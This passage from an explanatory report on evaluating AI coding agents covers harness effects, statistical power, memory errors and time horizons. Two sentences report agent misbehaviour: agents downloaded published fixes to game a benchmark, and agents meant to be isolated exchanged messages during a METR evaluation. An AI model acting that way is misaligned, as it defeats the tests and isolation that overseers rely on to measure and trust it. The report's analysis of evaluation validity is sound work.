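Setting tasks aside for tuning makes the test less sensitive, but often not by much. If the developer tuned the loop on 150 of the 500 tasks and tested it on the other 350, the same rates would give about 31 or 32 corrections and 14 corruptions. McNemar's statistic would fall from 9.6 to about 6.7, with a p-value of about 0.01.

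### A case study in what can go wrong

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran a large test of a coding loop and described its faults in unusual detail. The mini-swe-agent scaffold had up to four rounds to fix each of 55 real bugs from SWE-bench Lite. They used two models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and three levels of feedback. After a failed round, the agent received its previous patch, that patch and a list of the tests that still failed, or no information about the attempt. They ran each combination of bug, model and feedback five times, for a total of 1,650 runs.

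The researchers wrote their own scoring program because the official one could not conveniently score every round. Before using it, they tested it on known correct patches for 50 tasks, and it rejected 23 of them. For nine tasks it ran the tests with the wrong program, and for three others it misread the output because of colour codes. Without this check, no agent could have scored above 54%. The impossible tasks would also have shrunk the differences between arms and made the loop seem to stop improving sooner. The researchers fixed some of the faults, dropped ten tasks and added fifteen. The final set contains no tasks from Django or SymPy, two of the software projects in the benchmark, so its success rates do not describe SWE-bench Lite as a whole.

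The next table shows how many of the 55 tasks each model solved, counting a task as solved if at least 60% of its tests passed.

| Model | No information | Previous patch | Patch and failing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 26 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet | 47 | 47 | 49 |

The gap between the models is clear, but the differences between kinds of feedback could easily be chance (p = 0.61). When every test had to pass, the order for Haiku reversed, with 21 tasks solved without information and 16 with the list of failing tests. The experiment had only 11% power, so it would detect a true effect of the observed size about one time in nine, and its result is not evidence that feedback makes no difference. Reaching 80% power would take about 467 tasks. However, calculating power from the observed effect adds little to the p-value. Before starting, a tester should choose the smallest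 effect that would matter and work out how many tasks are needed to detect it.

The loop also used oracle feedback in its stopping rule, because it stopped as soon as a patch passed the scoring tests. At most 2.9% of rounds made a patch worse, and the researchers conclude that the loop is wasteful rather than harmful. But the agent never got to revise a patch that had already passed, so the experiment could not measure how often it would have broken one.

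Stopping on success also distorted the comparison between rounds. The scaffold filled the missing rounds with perfect scores, so a simple count included each one as a round that had failed to improve the patch. When the models were shown the failing tests, Sonnet appeared to improve its patch in only 4% of last rounds and Haiku in 5%. Among runs that still had something to fix, Sonnet improved its patch in 22% and Haiku in 9%.

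The average gain in Sonnet's best score fell from 0.156 in the first revision to 0.029 in the third, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the number of runs with room to improve also fell, from 113 to 49 out of 275. Averaged over only those runs, the gain fell from about 0.38 to 0.16, a much smaller decline in proportion. Even that decline may be partly due to easier tasks dropping out first. These data are therefore not enough to conclude that the agent was running out of useful changes. The proposed experiment avoids this problem by running every round on every task.

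The researchers also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the amount of code changed tended to shrink from one commit to the next. The same pattern appeared in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools, so it may reflect how people and programs edit code rather than a loop approaching its limit. Each commit was typically about 77% of the size of the one before in the AI-assisted sessions and 86% in the human ones. The human sessions came from older and different projects, which could account for that gap.

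## How far does a test result carry over to other scaffolds, longer runs and real use?

Even a well-designed test covers one model in one scaffold, on tasks of limited length, under conditions the tester controls. Developers then use the result to predict how the system will behave when one of these things changes. The prediction is most likely to fail when the change affects what information reaches the model or which states the system enters.

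### The same model in a different scaffold

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The questions involve web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that can ask for revisions. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted every question three times.

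The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst scaffold. It excludes attempts that hit a software fault affecting the Claude models.

| Model | Level 1 (53 questions) | Level 2 (86 harder questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

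Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. This was true of the Claude models at Level 1 but not at Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap.

Chance alone would almost always produce some gap between the best and worst of three scores. If three scaffolds all had a true accuracy of 80%, their best and worst scores over 258 independent attempts each would differ by about 4 points on average, so GPT-5.5's gaps are not much larger than chance would explain. The gap for Opus at Level 2 is 28 points if the faulty attempts are excluded but 14 if they are counted as failures, because the fault mostly affected its two better scaffolds. Leaving out the faulty attempts could overstate the gap if the fault was more common on hard questions.

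Differences in tools, rather than the loop itself, may account for much of Opus's improvement from 56% with ReAct to 84% with the planner, actor and rater. ReAct had a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. A third scaffold, which had the same tools as the planner, actor and rater but made Opus plan everything first, improved on ReAct by almost the same amount. The loop clearly did matter for Haiku. Its Level 1 accuracy was only 22.6% when it had to plan everything first, well below its accuracy in either of the other scaffolds.

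### When the scaffold manages the model's memory

The effect was larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the model must discover the rules by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for the same model on the same day: 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

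With the Standard harness, the model decides what to write in its notes, and the scaffold carries them forward. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the full results give a better comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
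|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same effort setting, changing the scaffold changed the score by 36 to 81 points. More reasoning generally helped with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter, which also cost less at every setting.

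Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Bigio and Sanders, 2026) had described the likely cause. It examined an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the official scaffold, which deleted the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again on every move. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and replacing this truncation with compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best. The reported gain also combines both changes, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

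Compaction replaces the history with the system's own summary, which the model then reads as input, so a mistake in the summary can last longer than the evidence against it. If the model wrongly decides at move 40 that red squares are walls, compaction may keep that conclusion and delete the moves that led to it, whereas truncation will eventually delete both. A score obtained with compaction partly measures how well the system summarises, which is useful if the deployed system will also compact its history.

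Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate the gap between models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement but a smaller one than the coverage suggested.

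### Studies that find small effects

Other comparisons suggest that the choice of scaffold hardly matters. METR (2026) measured two models' time horizons in its own general-purpose scaffolds and in the developers' commercial ones. To allow for chance, it repeatedly resampled the results and recalculated the horizons. In 50.7% of samples, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct. In only 14.5% of samples, GPT-5 had a longer time horizon in Codex than in METR's Triframe, which generates and rates several possible actions before each step. Neither difference was statistically significant.

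One scaffold could still be better than another, because a comparison between such uncertain estimates could miss a sizeable difference. METR (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5's time horizon.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, have stronger evidence because they also reran each model in an unchanged scaffold. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the result on a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the model in the same scaffold. Changing the model altered 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds.

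One of their results shows why the reruns were necessary. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run on the larger set. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap on its own. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. Small tests are even less stable. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), switching scaffolds changed a model's score by up to 4 tasks out of 15, but repeating one unchanged test changed it by 2.

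*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on 54 benchmarks, with two scaffolds for each model. After adjusting for differences between benchmarks, average scores varied by 45 points across models and 9 points across scaffolds. The range across models is large because they ran from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6. A 9-point difference between scaffolds could easily reverse the order of two leading models.

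### What could reconcile the results

Averages can hide effects that go in opposite directions. In Liu and Han's tests, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other scaffolds when running Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, but 14 points above mini-SWE-agent when running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found a similar pattern on safety benchmarks. The scaffold alone explained about 0.5% of the variation in results, while the combination of scaffold and benchmark explained about three times as much.

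The largest effects also tend to appear when one scaffold doesn't give the model something it needs. On ARC-AGI-3, the model was missing its earlier reasoning. OpenCode probably scored lower with Qwen3.8-27B because some replies reached a length limit. Claude Code prompted the model to continue these replies, but OpenCode did not, and nearly all of the 34 attempts that ended at the limit failed.

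All three coding scaffolds let the model run commands and edit files, and the edited files preserve much of its progress even if the context is lost. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, what the model has learned about the rules exists only in its context. This difference would explain why scaffolds mattered so much more in the games, but the explanation needs a direct test that changes only the memory on both kinds of task.

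Even on coding tasks, a generic scaffold can do much worse than a specialised one. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a specialised scaffold and 34% with a generic one on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed data from the same leaderboard and found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy at a given price than models did. Most of their comparisons were between a general scaffold and one built for the benchmark, so they cover a wider range of designs than Liu and Han's three finished products.

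Another reason for the disagreement is that scaffolds that solve similar numbers of tasks can use very different amounts of computation. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that three scaffolds differed by only 0 to 8 percentage points in success rate, but by a factor of about 40 in tokens per solved task. A developer with a fixed budget could therefore see a large effect from changing scaffolds, even when a test with generous limits finds almost none.

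### Longer runs reach different states

A short test can miss a failure because the run ends before the failure is possible. Suppose a scaffold compacts the history after every 100,000 tokens, and each compaction has a 5% chance of losing the user's instruction not to change the date format. If every test run ends within 60,000 tokens, the tester never sees a compaction. A job of a million tokens involves about ten, and the chance of losing the instruction at least once is

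1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

To reveal this problem, the tester needs long runs, or short runs that start from states saved late in long ones. More short runs from the beginning would not reveal it. Lowering the context limit makes compaction happen earlier and uses less compute, but it also changes the scaffold, so the measured failure rate may not apply to the original.

Long runs also contain more of the model's own mistakes, which can make later mistakes more likely through self-conditioning. Other failures depend on the scaffold. Mini-SWE-agent does not compact its history, and with Qwen3.8-27B it ran out of context on 11 of the 45 hard tasks in one of Liu and Han's runs. The model also failed most of these 11 tasks in the other scaffolds, so the overflow prevented fewer than 11 successes.

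### Errors in stored memory

When an agent saves notes between tasks, a mistake can outlast the run that produced it. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that store records of past tasks and retrieve the most relevant ones for new tasks. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output too. This helps if the stored output was right, but if it was wrong, the agent may repeat the error and save the result as another example, so errors can build up in the memory. Even a correct record can mislead an agent if the new task needs a different approach.

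Xiong and colleagues found that controlling which records entered the memory, and deleting poor ones, improved later performance. But a scaffold needs some way to recognise a poor record. A failing test can identify one, but an agent that judges its own work may approve and store a mistake it is prone to make.

A benchmark that empties an agent's memory before every task cannot detect how notes from earlier tasks affect later ones. To measure this, a tester can give two copies of the agent the same sequence of tasks, letting one keep its memory and clearing the other's before each task. The difference in their performance at task 50 shows the effect of the notes from the first 49 tasks. Task order can affect the result, since an early mistake can affect more tasks than a late one, so the tester should repeat the experiment with several orders. The tester should count each sequence as one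 run when estimating error, because all of its later tasks may depend on the same bad note.

### Tasks longer than the test suite

METR stresses that its time horizons refer to human working time, so a four-hour horizon does not mean a model can work independently for four hours. Models usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do.

To estimate a horizon, METR fits a curve of a model's success rate against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This requires tasks both shorter and longer than that. The task suite from January 2026 had 228 tasks, of which 31 took people at least eight hours and none took more than 30 hours, according to METR (2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore warned: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

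Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, its estimated horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve fitted to its results. METR (2026) found that other reasonable curve shapes could lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. The choice of tasks also adds uncertainty. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, around an estimate of about 12.

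*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that METR released in November 2026. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Success on long coding tasks may therefore be a poor guide to performance on equally long tasks that require judgement.

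### From the test to real use

Test conditions can make a task easier or harder than it would be in use. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked access, because a developer with a new bug has no published fix to download. In METR's tests, by contrast, GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help when there was no user to reply. Codex is mostly used with a person who can reply, so an automated test may underestimate it.

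METR's original tasks also differed from ordinary work. According to its researchers, whom Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, a program could score every task, no task involved other agents, and few tasks penalized mistakes or required careful use of a limited resource. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's results suggest. The comparison is useful but indirect, because employees choose which tasks to delegate and may judge success differently from an automatic scorer.

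An evaluation can also test something other than the intended system. In August 2026, METR found that agents that were supposed to be isolated during an evaluation had been exchanging messages, so the results described a group of agents rather than one agent working alone.

### When predictions change the data

A system can also change the conditions that its test was meant to represent. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call this performative prediction in their 2020 paper of that name. Let θ be the system's settings and D(θ) the data that arise when people use the system with those settings. Settings θ* are a stable point if they give the lowest average error on D(θ*), the data they help to produce, so retraining on those data leaves them unchanged.

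For example, an app forecasts the travel time on a road. Drivers avoid the road when the forecast is long, so the actual average time in minutes is

actual time = 60 − 0.5 × forecast

Suppose a trip took 50 minutes on average before the app existed. A forecast of 50 minutes is right on average for the old data, but once the app publishes it, drivers go elsewhere and the trip takes 35 minutes. The developer then retrains the app after each round.

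| Round | Forecast | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 35.0 |
| 2 | 35.0 | 42.5 |
| 3 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 38.8 | 40.6 |
| 5 | 40.6 | 39.7 |

The stable point is 40 minutes, because a forecast of 40 produces an average of 40. Each round halves the distance from 40. If drivers reacted more strongly, with an actual time of 88 − 1.2 × forecast, the stable point would still be 40, but each round would increase the distance by 20%. A test on the old data would not distinguish these two cases.

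Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to the system, γ how sharply the error curve bends upwards around its minimum, and β how quickly its slope can change. With half the squared error as the measure, γ and β are both 1 in this example, while ε is 0.5 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. The proof requires an error curve with a single well-defined minimum, so it does not cover the training of large language models.

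A stable point is also not always the best one available. A different forecast might make travel times more regular and so reduce the average error, even though retraining would move the app away from that forecast.

Each patch accepted from the coding agent becomes part of the code in which people find the next bugs. Users may also give the agent harder problems once it has handled the easy ones. Its success rate on last year's bug reports therefore measures how well it handles the kind of tasks that came in before anyone used it, and the developer needs to measure it again on tasks that arrive afterwards.

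### What a justified claim includes

A claim based on a test should state the model and its settings, the scaffold version, the task population, the budget, the run length and the margin of error. In Liu and Han's data, for example, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in OpenCode 1.18 solved an average of 83.6% of 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified over two runs. It had no web access and a fixed step limit, and each attempt cost about 0.15 yuan on average. The margin of error, which reflects the choice of tasks and the variation between runs, is about 3 percentage points either way.

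Even within one benchmark, the result depends on which tasks are included. Those 445 tasks exclude 45 that annotators expected to take a person more than an hour. On these harder tasks, the same model and scaffold solved 27 (60%) in each of two runs, with a margin of error of about 14 points. Neither margin accounts for a different scaffold, a memory that persists between tasks, or users who change what they ask for.
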